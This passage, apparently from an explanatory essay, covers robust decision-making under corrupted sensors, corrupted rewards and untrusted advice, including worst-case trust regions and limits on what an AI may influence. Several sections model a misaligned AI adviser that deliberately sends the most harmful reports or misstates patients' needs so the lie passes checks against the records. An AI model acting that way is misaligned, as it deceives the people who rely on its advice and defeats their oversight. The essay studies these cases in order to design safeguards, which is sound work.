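| Detector | Chance of falsification after an alarm | Chance of falsification after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern test | 9% | 0.5% |
| Forecast test | 3% | 0.9% |

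An alarm is a good reason to look for an independent check, but the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that the data are clean. A forger who imitates an ordinary state of the grid should be able to pass the pattern test.

Detectors can also use the grid's layout. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) adds constraints derived from the loops that the grid's lines form. In simulations on grids of 14 to 118 junctions, these constraints separated normal from falsified readings better than methods based on data alone. The falsified readings came from a program that had learned the grid's behaviour from past data, and imperfect imitation can leave detectable errors. False readings that fit the linear model exactly would also satisfy the loop constraints.

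Another approach is to limit the error without necessarily removing it. *Cyber-Resilient System Identification for Power Grid through Bayesian Integration* (2025) reports a method that cut the estimation error under targeted false data by more than 70 per cent in simulated grids of 30 to over 3,000 junctions. For a grid of 2,383 junctions, each update took less than a minute on a laptop, so an operator could plausibly use the method in real time. Whether the remaining error is tolerable depends on the margin. In the substation example, a 70 per cent reduction would still make line B appear to have 9 megawatts to spare when it had none.

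### How many sensors can be false before the truth is lost?

The substation's three meters can show that one of them is false but not which one. Recovering the true state takes more meters than detecting a false reading. Let d be the smallest number of meters that any change in the state would affect. Ignoring ordinary meter error, false readings on fewer than d meters always leave an inconsistency. Recovering the true state when up to q meters are false requires d > 2q.

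The factor of two arises because a forger does not have to falsify every reading that distinguishes two states. Suppose moving from the true state to another would change 2q readings. If the forger makes q of those changes, the operator has two equally good explanations. Either the true state holds and those q meters are false, or the other state holds and the remaining q are false. In the substation, any change in A or B affects at least two meters, so d is 2 and the operator can detect one false meter but cannot correct it.

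*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proves a version for linear systems that change over time. The operator collects readings over several time steps, and a sensor counts towards d if the change in the initial state would affect its reading at any step. The proof assumes that the same sensors are false throughout, though they can report anything. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a review of this field, defends that assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor is slow, and that whoever has done so will probably keep control of it.

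No method can guarantee recovery of a system's true state if half or more of its sensors may be false. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all linear systems allow recovery when fewer than half are false, given enough time steps. That means at most one false sensor out of three or four, and two out of five.

The limit is easiest to see when every sensor measures the same thing. If three meters on line B read 80, 80 and 50, and at most one is false, the flow is 80. If four meters read 80, 80, 50 and 50, and up to two may be false, the readings can't show whether the flow is 80 or 50.

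Even when most meters are correct, their readings may not reveal which ones are false. Suppose the substation adds a second meter to each line, making five in all, and both meters on B falsely read 50. The readings are 60 and 60 for A, 50 and 50 for B, and 140 for the total. The explanation with the fewest false meters is that the total is wrong and B carries 50, which is mistaken even though three of the five meters are correct. Here d is 3, so a single set of readings can correct only one false meter.

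Real grids can fall short of the limit for similar reasons. Fawzi and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 14 junctions and 35 sensors, for which the limit would be 17 false sensors. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data can take impractically long, so they used a faster approximation. Over 200 runs for each number of false sensors, it always recovered the state with up to 4 false sensors, and more than 90 per cent of the time with up to 12. But the simulation picked the false sensors at random, whereas an opponent would choose the most damaging ones. It also exempted the only sensor that measured a generator's rotor angle, because the state is unrecoverable without it. If an opponent can reach that sensor, recovery on this grid is not guaranteed even with one false reading.

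A better control rule for the grid would not overcome this limit. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that if a control rule can use the sensors to bring a linear system to its target quickly enough despite q false sensors, then the system's state can be recovered despite that many false sensors.

An operator who cannot recover the state may still be able to act safely. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) proposes considering every state that is plausible given that some sensors may be false. If three meters read 60, 50 and 140, and at most one is false, line B carries either 50 or 80. Sending 30 more megawatts along it is dangerous in one of those cases, while leaving the flow unchanged is safe in both. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) addresses the same problem when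 too many sensors are false for a unique answer.

### Learning from a score that may be false

Known physical laws link the grid's readings, but a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error which situations earn a high reward, may have only the reward signal. Everitt and colleagues measure such a system's performance by regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than a system that knew the truth from the start. They prove that if the true rewards and the corruption could take any form, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible strategy.

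The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. If a situation's true reward is r in one world, it is 1 − r in the other, but the mirror world's reward signal is corrupted so that the system observes the same numbers in both. The system must therefore behave identically in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. When the household robot gets a perfect score in the shower, the score may be correct or the sensor may be broken, and spending more time there won't reveal which.

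Limiting the corruption is not enough by itself. In one construction, at most two situations have false rewards, and most situations are reasonably good. Even if a Bayesian learner knows all this, its long-run regret can still reach 0.9 per step, close to the maximum of 1, when ten situations might be corrupt and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learner cannot find out which rewards are false, so it settles on the situation with the most promising signal, which may be false.

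This result concerns the worst case. A Bayesian learner with accurate prior beliefs can still do well on average, which is all we could expect from the expected-value rule for alarms. But the result means that collecting more of the same data is not enough to turn that average performance into a guarantee.

Additional sources of feedback can guarantee that the true rewards are identifiable. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, at most one of which corrupts its readings. It reads a reward of 0 in the first room and 1 in the second. If it can only measure the room it is in, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If it can measure both rooms from either one, and gets 0 and 1 each time, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both rooms would have to be corrupting its readings.

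Everitt and colleagues show that a system can learn the true rewards if it can observe each one from a place known to be safe, or from more than 2q places of which at most q are corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote gives the true reward, as with identical meters. The extra observations might come from a person who occasionally makes a careful assessment, or from watching an expert at work. But if the person makes the same mistake every time, hearing from them in more places doesn't help.

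### What redundancy, independence and protection each buy

Redundancy handles isolated errors well. If each meter on a line has an independent 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that most are false is 0.7 per cent with three meters and 0.1 per cent with five.

Adding meters, like repeating tests on one computer, cannot reduce the risk below that of a shared weakness. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that someone breaks into the network that carries all the readings, the risk with five meters rises to about 1.1 per cent. Meters that report by separate routes avoid that shared risk. Independence also makes the limits on false sensors more useful, because an operator needs some reason to think that fewer than half the sensors are false before trusting a majority.

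A protected sensor, one that a forger cannot reach, does not need a majority of the other sensors to confirm it. In the linear grid model, the operator can prevent falsifications that fit the physics by protecting enough meters to calculate the whole state from them alone, because any false change in the state would have to show up on at least one protected meter. This takes at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns, so the substation needs two of its three meters protected. The nonlinear version of the 14-junction grid that Hoque and colleagues simulated has 27 unknowns and 72 measurements, so full protection would be expensive.

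An operator who cannot afford that can protect the readings on which the most dangerous decisions depend. One protected meter on line B would read 80 and rule out the extra 30 megawatts, whatever the other meters read. The protection has to cover the measurement as well as its transmission. Encryption stops a forger from changing a reading on its way to the control centre, but if someone has interfered with the sensor inside the meter, the meter will encrypt a false reading.

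## Which rule is safest if the corruption could take any form?

A supervisor may be unable to protect the inputs and may not know how someone would falsify them. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) calculate how far such a supervisor can still rely on advice by looking for the rule with the best worst-case guarantee.

Their adviser, which could be an AI system or a person, knows something about the state of the world and reports a belief, such as a 70 per cent chance that a patient is sick. With probability α, the alignment probability, the report is truthful. Otherwise the adviser is misaligned and can send any message. The supervisor knows α but can't tell a truthful report from a false one, and may also have private information. A rule specifies what the supervisor will do after each possible report, and its guarantee is:

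guarantee = α × (expected payoff from truthful reports) + (1−α) × (expected payoff from the most harmful reports)

The supervisor's rule determines which reports are most harmful, since a report does no harm if the supervisor ignores it. Dworczak and Smolin use the worst case because the supervisor cannot rule out any output. They do not assume that misaligned systems actually aim to cause harm.

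### Following advice part of the way

In an invented example, a dam operator can set a floodgate anywhere from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). The chance of a flood is 50%. The right setting is 1 if a flood is coming and 0 if not, and the operator's loss is the squared distance from the right setting. Without advice, the best setting is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25.

A forecasting system knows whether a flood is coming and reports it truthfully with probability α. Suppose the operator sets the gate at a after a report of a flood and at 1−a after a report of no flood. If a is above 0.5, the most harmful reports are always the opposite of the truth, so the expected loss in the worst case is:

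α(1−a)² + (1−α)a²

The worst-case expected loss is lowest when a equals α. If α is 0.75, the operator should open the gate three-quarters of the way after a report of a flood, which limits the expected loss to 0.1875. Opening it fully would give a worst-case expected loss of 0.25, no better than ignoring the report.

Stopping part of the way is best because each further movement of the gate reduces the loss by less if the report is true and increases it by more if the report is false. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 reduces the loss by 0.19 if the report is true and increases it by 0.31 if the report is false. Moving from 0.75 to 1 reduces the loss by only another 0.06 if the report is true and increases it by another 0.44 if the report is false.

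### The trust region

Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to one with a trust region, a set of beliefs that the supervisor accepts as reported. If the reported belief is inside the region, the supervisor combines it with any private information by Bayes' rule and takes the best action. If it is outside, the supervisor acts as if the adviser had reported a belief on the region's boundary. In the floodgate example with α at 0.75, the region runs from 25 to 75 per cent, so the operator treats a report that a flood is certain as a report of 75 per cent.

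When the boundary has many points, the supervisor uses the one whose best action would lose the least if the report were true. Formally, the distance from a reported belief m to a trusted belief m′ is:

D(m, m′) = (payoff at m from the best action for m) − (payoff at m from the best action for m′)

Mathematicians call this a Bregman distance. For the floodgate, it is simply the squared difference between the two probabilities.

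Treating an extreme report as a boundary report is better than ignoring it, because ignoring it would waste the extreme reports that are truthful. Treating it this way also gives a misaligned adviser no extra power, because the adviser could have reported the boundary belief itself. Moderate reports are credible because a misaligned adviser does the most harm by pushing the supervisor as far as possible in the wrong direction, and a report in the middle of the region wouldn't do that.

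Dworczak and Smolin apply the rule to a doctor who must decide whether a patient needs more tests. An AI system reads the patient's x-ray and reports the chance of illness, and the doctor forms a separate opinion from an interview. Both estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, and a correct decision is worth the same for sick and healthy patients. When α is above one half, the lower end of the trust region is:

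[√((1−α)(1+2α)) − (1−α)] / 2α

The upper end is one minus this figure.

| Alignment probability | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Suppose α is 75 per cent, the interview suggests a 20 per cent chance of illness, and the AI reports 99 per cent. If the doctor takes the report at face value, the combined estimate is 96 per cent, and the doctor orders tests. Under the robust rule, the report counts as 64 per cent, the combined estimate is 31 per cent, and the doctor doesn't order tests. The AI's report alone never justifies tests under this rule. Dworczak and Smolin note that hospitals mostly use imaging AI with similar caution, as a second reader or to decide which patients to see first.

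If missing an illness is worse than testing a healthy patient, the whole region shifts upwards, towards beliefs at which new information would change the doctor's decisions least. The doctor then accepts higher reports at face value and becomes more sceptical of low ones. With more than two states, the region is still in one piece, but its shape can be complicated, and Dworczak and Smolin do not expect a tractable general formula.

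A supervisor with several advisers can compare their reports to limit the influence of extreme ones. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) finds that, for one standard measure of error, the best robust forecast is a truncated mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. If five experts report 10, 60, 70, 70 and 99 per cent, and one of them may be lying, dropping one report from each end gives a forecast of 67 per cent. A supervisor can also limit the damage by choosing beforehand what the adviser may influence, an approach studied in *Friend or Foe* (2025).

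### Why the rule needs no promise

Some rules work only if the decision-maker commits to them in advance and keeps to them even when another action looks better. The trust-region rule doesn't require that commitment, because the action it recommends is also the best response to the report once it arrives.

The x-ray example, with 10,000 patients and α at 75 per cent, shows why. The truthful adviser reports a chance of illness below 36 per cent for 2,703 patients, of whom 487 are sick. To do the most harm, the misaligned adviser sends low reports for the 1,250 patients it considers more likely than not to be sick, and 938 of them are. Low reports therefore cover 3,953 patients, of whom 1,425, or 36 per cent, are sick. A doctor who knew exactly how the adviser lied would still take a low report to mean a 36 per cent chance of illness, which is the boundary of the trust region.

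This holds for every low report, and not just on average, only if the misaligned adviser spreads its false reports in the right proportions. Dworczak and Smolin show how it can do this when there are two states. More generally, they prove that if the possible reports and the supervisor's possible private information are finite in number, there is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own. They still recommend writing the rule down beforehand, so that decisions do not depend on informal judgements of trust.

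Committing to a rule in advance does help against manipulators with limited aims and means. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies cases such as a bank that bases its lending on credit scores. The more weight the bank gives the score, the harder borrowers work to inflate it. In the paper's example, a bank that keeps updating its formula to fit the latest data might settle on a weight of 0.7. A weight of 0.6 would lead to more accurate decisions, because borrowers would manipulate their scores less. But the cleaner scores would then justify a weight of 0.75, so the bank has to resist raising the weight.

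Promising to rely less on the data discourages borrowers from manipulating their scores, because they do so only as far as it benefits them. But in *Robust Trust*, the misaligned adviser can lie without penalty and gains whatever the supervisor loses, so the supervisor gets no advantage from announcing the rule first.

### The threshold when there are only two actions

Suppose the supervisor must choose between two actions and has no private information. Let G be the second action's average gain over the first in the cases where it is better, multiplied by the share of cases where that happens. Let L be its average loss in the cases where it is worse, multiplied by their share. For example, if the second action is better in 60 per cent of cases, by 0.5 on average, and worse in the other 40 per cent, by 0.25 on average, then G is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and L is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

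We count the payoff from the first action as zero. Without advice, always taking the second action yields G − L, so the fallback is worth the larger of zero and G − L, which is 0.2 here.

Now suppose the supervisor always follows the advice. A truthful adviser recommends the second action only when it is better, which yields G. The most harmful adviser recommends it only when it is worse, which yields −L. The guarantee is therefore:

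αG − (1−α)L

This beats always taking the first action if α is greater than L/(G+L). It beats always taking the second if αG − (1−α)L is greater than G − L, which simplifies to α greater than G/(G+L). Following the advice has to beat both, so the condition is:

α > max(G, L) / (G + L)

With G at 0.3 and L at 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. If α is 0.8, following the advice guarantees 0.22, which is better than the fallback's 0.2. If α is 0.7, it guarantees only 0.18.

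The threshold is never below one half, and it rises as one action becomes the clear favourite. If L were only 0.01, the threshold would be 0.97. When the second action is nearly always right, an adviser has little to add and can do a lot of harm by talking the supervisor out of that action.

Following the advice some of the time doesn't help. At an α of 0.7, following every recommendation against the second action saves 0.07 when the adviser is truthful and loses 0.09 when it is misaligned, for a net loss of 0.02. Following half of them halves both figures, for a net loss of 0.01. The supervisor should therefore follow all such recommendations or none, however many states there are. The floodgate operator could do better by opening the gate halfway, because that is a different action with its own losses.

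The doctor also has only two actions, to test or not to test, but because of the interview, the doctor's trust region grows gradually as α rises. A slightly higher report from the AI changes the decision only for patients the doctor was already almost willing to test, so the doctor can rely on the AI to many different degrees.

### How unreliable can a useful adviser be?

With two states, advice has guaranteed value only if α is above one half. At one half, a misaligned adviser that always reports the opposite of the truth exactly cancels out the truthful reports. For the floodgate operator, a flood would then follow half the reports of a flood and half the reports of no flood. If α is lower, the misaligned adviser can achieve the same result by lying less often.

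Cancelling truthful reports is harder when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose a missing aircraft is equally likely to be in any of ten sectors, and a rescue team has time to search one. An adviser knows the right sector and names it truthfully with probability α = 0.2. If the team searches the named sector, it will find the aircraft at least 20 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent without advice. The adviser may lie the other 80 per cent of the time, but it has to spread its lies over nine wrong sectors, so each sector it doesn't name has less than a 9 per cent chance of being right. The advice becomes worthless only if α is one-tenth or less.

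Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N states, the minimum useful α lies between 1/N and one half. Where it falls depends on what the adviser knows. Even with many states, it can stay at one half if every report has an equally likely opposite that a misaligned adviser can use to cancel it. Having few options also raises the minimum. If the rescue team could only search one particular sector or stay at base, the two-action threshold would apply, and α would have to be above one half.

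### Can α stand for the chance of clean inputs?

Dworczak and Smolin write about misaligned advisers, and they do not claim that α can be the probability that a sound system has clean data. Their closest case is one in which an adversary intercepts and alters messages between allies. Extending the model to corrupted inputs is an interpretation, but a reasonable one, because the supervisor again receives a report that is correct with some probability and could otherwise be anything. The guarantee, the trust region and the thresholds then carry over under four conditions:

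- The system's reports are right on average when the data are clean. An optimiser's scores usually need shrinking before they meet this condition.
- α is the chance that the data behind this particular recommendation are clean. In a search over many options, this can be far lower than the chance that any one score is clean.
- Corruption is equally likely whatever the true state. An opponent who forges data mainly during real attacks breaks this condition.
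- Whatever corrupts the system's data does not also affect the supervisor's private information.

Even then, the worst case can be too pessimistic. The misaligned adviser in the model has the correct information, can send any message, and chooses the most harmful one. A worn-out sensor's errors are not chosen this way, and a forger who controls one meter cannot produce every possible reading.

The earlier alarm example, in which a missed event is ten times as bad as a needless response, shows roughly how much this matters. The table gives the highest chance of corruption at which following the alarm is still better than ignoring it.

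| What the corrupted data do | Highest tolerable chance of corruption |
|---|---|
| Set off the alarm at random, half the time | 16.1% |
| Always set off the alarm | 8.7% |
| Set off the alarm exactly when clean data would not, and silence it when they would | 8.0% |
| Never set off the alarm | No limit |

A supervisor who plans for the worst case will tolerate only half as much corruption as one who knows that it is random. But an opponent needs very little knowledge to come close to the worst case. Real events are so rare that an opponent who sets off the alarm every time does almost as much harm as one who knows when each alarm would be false. The worst-case rule is much too cautious for a sensor that fails silently, since any alarm it gives is as reliable as one from clean data.

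A supervisor who knows the limits of the corruption can plan for the worst case within those limits. For example, if at most one of the substation's meters is false, the operator has to plan for only the two possible flows on line B.

### Does planning for the worst throw away knowledge?

A Bayesian will object that supervisors usually know something about how corruption happens, and that a worst-case rule ignores it. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe how a Bayesian can use this knowledge. Let σ be the probability of a report if the source works as stated, ρ its probability if something else produced the report, and τ the degree of trust in the source. In each state of the world, the Bayesian takes the probability of the report to be:

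τσ + (1−τ)ρ

The rest is Bayes' rule. One consequence is that rare reports are suspicious even when they are not extreme. Noor and Yang give the example of an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money, a request so unlikely that the email is probably a scam.

Suppose a warning system can issue two codes and, when its inputs are sound, each is ten times as likely during a real event as at other times. The common code then appears in 20 per cent of events and the rare one in 0.2 per cent. If the supervisor is 95 per cent confident that the inputs are sound, and corrupted inputs produce each code 1 per cent of the time whether or not there is an event, the common code is still 9.8 times as likely during a real event. The rare code is only 3.5 times as likely, because a larger share of its appearances come from corruption.

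The trust-region rule fits the same formula. If τ equals α and ρ describes the most harmful reports, the formula gives the beliefs of the doctor in the x-ray example. The disagreement is therefore about ρ, for which the Bayesian uses the most plausible account of the corruption and the worst-case rule uses the most damaging one.

Either choice can go wrong. In the floodgate example with α at 0.75, suppose the operator believes the only possible corruption is a sensor stuck on "no flood". A report of a flood must then be true, so the operator opens the gate fully. After a report of no flood, the chance of a flood is 20 per cent, and the best setting is 0.2. The table gives the expected losses if the operator is right about the sensor and if an opponent is instead choosing the most harmful reports.

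| Rule | Stuck sensor | Most harmful reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian rule that assumes a stuck sensor | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Worst-case rule | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| Ignore the reports | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If these are the only two possibilities, the Bayesian rule has the lower expected loss when the operator is at least 57 per cent sure that the sensor is stuck. An operator who can estimate the probability that it is stuck could do better still by calculating the best rule for that probability.

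People usually defend the worst-case rule by arguing that nobody can reliably estimate how likely each form of corruption is. This argument is convincing when an opponent can learn what the supervisor believes, because the opponent can then choose a corruption that the supervisor considers implausible. It is much less convincing for ordinary faults, which don't adapt to anyone's beliefs.

The worst-case rule also requires an estimate of α, and a supervisor who has no idea how likely corruption is may have no better idea of α. Using the lowest credible value partly solves this problem. A rule's guarantee can only improve as α rises, so it will still hold if the inputs are cleaner than the supervisor assumed. However, a lower α shrinks the trust region, and with two states the region disappears when α is one half or below.

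### Should a known deceiver get any weight?

A simpler rule for sources with a record of deception is to give their unverifiable claims no weight, even as a starting point. One argument for this rule is that scaling down a dishonest forecast can't correct it. If a company cuts every sales forecast by a third, a manager who wants a project approved can raise the forecast by 50% to cancel the cut.

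This is a good objection to scaling but not to the trust region, because exaggerating a report beyond the region's boundary makes no further difference.

A better argument for giving no weight is that a deceiver's record is a poor guide to α. The supervisor can estimate α only from claims that someone has checked, and a deceiver can tell the truth about those and lie about the rest. If 90 per cent of a source's checked claims were true, but it lies about half the claims nobody can check, then α for such a claim is 0.5. With two states or two actions, the robust rule then also gives the claim no weight. Even a perfect record offers limited reassurance, because a deceiver may build one before telling an important lie.

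The two rules disagree when there are many options. The adviser who names the right sector only 20 per cent of the time is certainly a deceiver, but a rescue team that ignores the advice halves its guaranteed chance of finding the aircraft. To benefit from the advice, the team needs good reason to believe that the 20 per cent rate applies to this search, and it has none if the adviser lies whenever the stakes are high.

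Knowing a deceiver's motive can also make its claims useful. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) model an AI that observes several facts, each either 0 or 1. A person tries to guess them correctly, while the AI wants as many guesses as possible to be 1. The person knows the AI's reporting strategy and can always ignore its reports, so they need do no worse than without them. In one example with six facts, the person can expect up to 26 per cent more correct guesses than without the AI. However, Yachbes and Tardos prove that the improvement can never exceed 50 per cent, so such an adviser is only moderately useful even when its motive is fully understood.

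Giving deceivers no weight may also give sources a reason to stay honest, a benefit that calculations about a single decision leave out. Like the bank that underuses credit scores, the supervisor would have to keep to the policy even when a particular claim looked useful. This works only on people and organisations that care about being believed, so it will not make a faulty sensor more accurate.

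A supervisor who gives no weight to a source's claims can still use them to decide what to check. If a known deceiver names a sector, a radar sweep of that sector is as reliable as if anyone else had suggested it. However, a team that follows every such lead lets the deceiver decide how it uses its time.

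## How can the damage from bad advice be limited in advance?

Before any advice arrives, a supervisor can limit the harm from bad advice by restricting which decisions the system can affect. The supervisor can also choose a way of acting on advice that caps the loss at a known amount if the advice is wrong.

### Restricting what the system may influence

In *Friend or Foe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang study a decision-maker, such as a hospital, that chooses which patient attributes an AI may use. The AI is either aligned and truthful, or misaligned and does as much harm as it can without being detected.

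In their example, 40 per cent of patients need a risky treatment. The hospital gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating a patient who doesn't, and gets 0 for leaving a patient untreated. Without the AI, it should treat nobody, because treating everyone would average −0.2 per patient.

The hospital now gives the AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, without knowing how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, so the hospital treats them and gets 0.4. At worst, the smaller group again contains exactly those patients, but the AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. The hospital then treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

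Here G is 0.4 and L is 0.6, so by the earlier threshold for two actions, using the AI in this way is better than treating nobody only if the best case has a weight above 0.6.

The hospital can't expose this lie by comparing the report with its records. The records show that 40 per cent of all patients need treatment, and both accounts match:

- Truth: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4
- Lie: 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.4

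The known average doesn't determine how much each group needs. Falsified meter readings that obey the physics of the grid pass the residual test for a similar reason. Records for each age group don't help either, because the AI can misreport need within each one in the same way.

Treating a few patients and watching the results would be a better check. If two-thirds of the larger group needed treatment, the chance that none of five randomly chosen patients needed it would be 0.4 per cent.

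### Why a small segment caps the harm

Suppose the AI can use only an attribute that singles out 10 per cent of patients. To get the other 90 per cent treated, it would have to report that at least half of them, or at least 45 per cent of all patients, need treatment. That contradicts the records. The AI can therefore get at most 10 per cent of patients treated, and the hospital's payoff lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

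This protection fails if the segment is too large. If the segment is 25 per cent of patients, the AI can report that half of the remaining 75 per cent need treatment. That is 37.5 per cent of all patients, which fits the records. In the worst case, the hospital treats that 75 per cent, including everyone who doesn't need treatment, and gets −0.45.

| Share of patients the AI can single out | Best case | Worst case | Expected payoff if the best case has weight 0.65 |
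|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Just under 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.06 |
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.45 | 0.005 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.05 |

At a weight of 0.65, the 40 per cent split is better than treating nobody, but a segment of just under 20 per cent is better still. The smaller segment is best whenever the weight is between one half and two-thirds. Above two-thirds, the hospital should use the 40 per cent split, and below one half, it should give the AI no attributes.

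When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, there is no such middle range. Each extra patient the AI can affect improves the best case as much as it worsens the worst case, so a hospital that maximises its expected payoff should switch from no reliance to full reliance at a weight of one half. A cap is still useful if the hospital has a fixed limit on harm. If 30 per cent of patients need treatment and the hospital will accept mistreating at most 10 per cent, it can cap the share of patients the AI singles out at 10 per cent.

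The hospital can also restrict the AI sooner in some groups than in others. Suppose 65 per cent of one group and 52 per cent of another need treatment. The formulas in *Friend or Foe* imply that the hospital should restrict the AI to about 30 per cent of the first group once the worst case has a weight above 12.5 per cent. In the second group, a safe segment would cover only about 4 per cent of patients and sacrifice nearly all of the benefit, so the hospital should wait until the weight reaches about 48 per cent.

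Sometimes the hospital also knows how much an attribute could reveal. Fudenberg and Liang find that a moderately cautious hospital should choose attributes that can prove a patient needs treatment but can't prove that a patient doesn't. Even if a misaligned AI then gets the wrong patients treated, some of them will benefit. When 30 per cent of patients need treatment, this choice makes some reliance on the AI worthwhile until the hospital gives the worst case a weight of about 71 per cent, rather than 50 per cent.

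*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) also supports delegating selectively. It proves that when an AI's values differ from a person's, handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Handing over particular types of problem can be rational with only moderate alignment, if the AI is accurate enough or can do things the person can't.

Fudenberg and Liang assume that the patients' attributes are correct and that a misaligned AI lies about what they mean. But a forger who can alter patient records could move extra patients into the segment, so the hospital should also cap the number of patients it treats on the AI's advice.

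### Renting or buying on an untrusted forecast

Computer scientists have studied how to act on untrusted advice when decisions are irrevocable and the future is unknown. They divide a rule's cost by the lowest cost possible for someone who knew the future. The rule's consistency is the highest value of this ratio when the advice is right, and its robustness is the highest value when the advice can be anything, including a malicious lie. Lower numbers are better for both.

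The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, and doesn't know how long the season will last. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b, which never costs more than twice the minimum. A skier who trusts a forecast completely would buy on the first day if it predicts at least b days, and otherwise rent throughout. This is ideal when the forecast is right, but if it predicts a short season and the season is very long, the skier can overpay without limit.

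Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of their 2018 conference paper, propose a compromise with a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1. A smaller λ means more trust:

- If the forecast is at least b days, buy on day λb.
- If the forecast is shorter, buy on day b/λ.

Both days are rounded up. This rule has a consistency of 1 + λ and a robustness of 1 + 1/λ.

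| λ | Most the skier pays if the forecast is right | Most the skier pays if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the minimum | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 0.25 | 1.25 times | 5 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 11 times |

Suppose skis cost 100, λ is 0.5 and the forecast is for a long season. The skier rents for 49 days and buys on day 50, paying 149. If the season lasts 100 days or more, the least the skier could have paid was 100, so the ratio is 1.49. The worst outcome is a season that ends on day 50. Renting throughout would have cost 50, so the ratio is 2.98. Buying earlier saves rent if the forecast is right, but raises the worst-case ratio if it is wrong.

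The skier can choose λ by deciding how large a loss is tolerable, without estimating how reliable the forecast is. If the skier does have an estimate of reliability, they could weight the two guarantees by the alignment probability α, and the best λ would be √((1−α)/α). This is 0.5 when α is 80 per cent and rises to 1 when α falls to 50 per cent, where the skier ignores the forecast.

*Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) improves the rule for forecasts of fewer than b days by having the skier buy on day b instead of day b/λ. This costs nothing extra when the forecast is right, because the season ends before the purchase. When the forecast is wrong, the skier in the example pays at most 199 instead of 299.

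They also proved that no rule with a fixed purchase day can improve on one of their two guarantees without worsening the other, however detailed the advice. The skier has to buy early to do well when a forecast of a long season is right, but an opponent can always end the season on the day of the purchase.

Choosing the day at random makes this harder for the opponent. With skis costing 100 and λ at 0.5, a randomised rule from Kumar and colleagues lowers the guarantees from 1.5 and 3 to about 1.27 and 2.61. These are limits on the average cost, and they hold only if the opponent can't find out which day the skier drew.

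### What newer results add

The guarantees can also depend on the specific forecast. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) improves the rule for forecasts only slightly longer than the break-even point. With the same skis and λ, a skier with a forecast of 110 days should plan to buy on day 111. If the forecast is right, the skier rents throughout and pays 1.1 times the minimum. If it is wrong, the skier pays at most 2.1 times the minimum. Buying on day 50 would give a worse guarantee in both cases. When two options are nearly equal in value according to the advice, the supervisor gives up little by choosing the one that is safer if the advice is wrong.

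The amount of performance given up for protection against bad advice varies between problems. In bin packing, where items must be fitted into as few containers as possible, performance is measured by the ratio of containers used to the minimum needed. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that accepting a ratio of 1.55 instead of 1.5 when the advice is right improves their worst-case guarantee from 6 to 5.1. The sacrifice is greater in a problem from *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (2026), in which a seller must accept or refuse each offer as it arrives. If the forecasts of the offers can be wrong in any way, a seller who wants 75 per cent of the best offer when they are right can guarantee only 25 per cent when they are wrong. Raising the second figure by one percentage point lowers the first by the same amount.

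Forecasts often give probabilities instead of a single number. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) shows how to use such forecasts while keeping a worst-case guarantee in the ski rental problem, where someone must choose between renting and buying without knowing how long they will ski. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) proves that if the extra cost under a correct forecast grows no faster than √b, where b is the cost of buying, then the possible extra cost under a wrong one must grow at least as fast as b log b.

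Consistency and robustness describe performance only when the advice is perfect or arbitrarily wrong. A slightly outdated input usually causes a small error, and *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey, warns that a rule with an optimal pair of guarantees can still perform badly when the advice is slightly wrong. A supervisor who expects stale data more often than forged data should therefore ask how quickly performance worsens as the error grows. *Competitive Sequencing with Noisy Advice* (Angelopoulos, Arsénio and Kamali, 2021) studies rules for users who know the maximum number of errors in the advice. A supervisor who knows that at most one sensor is false has this kind of information.

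*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies repeated games against an opponent that learns from experience. It proves that no method can, in every such game, both exploit roughly accurate advice and stay safe when the advice is wrong.

### Following a plan only some of the time

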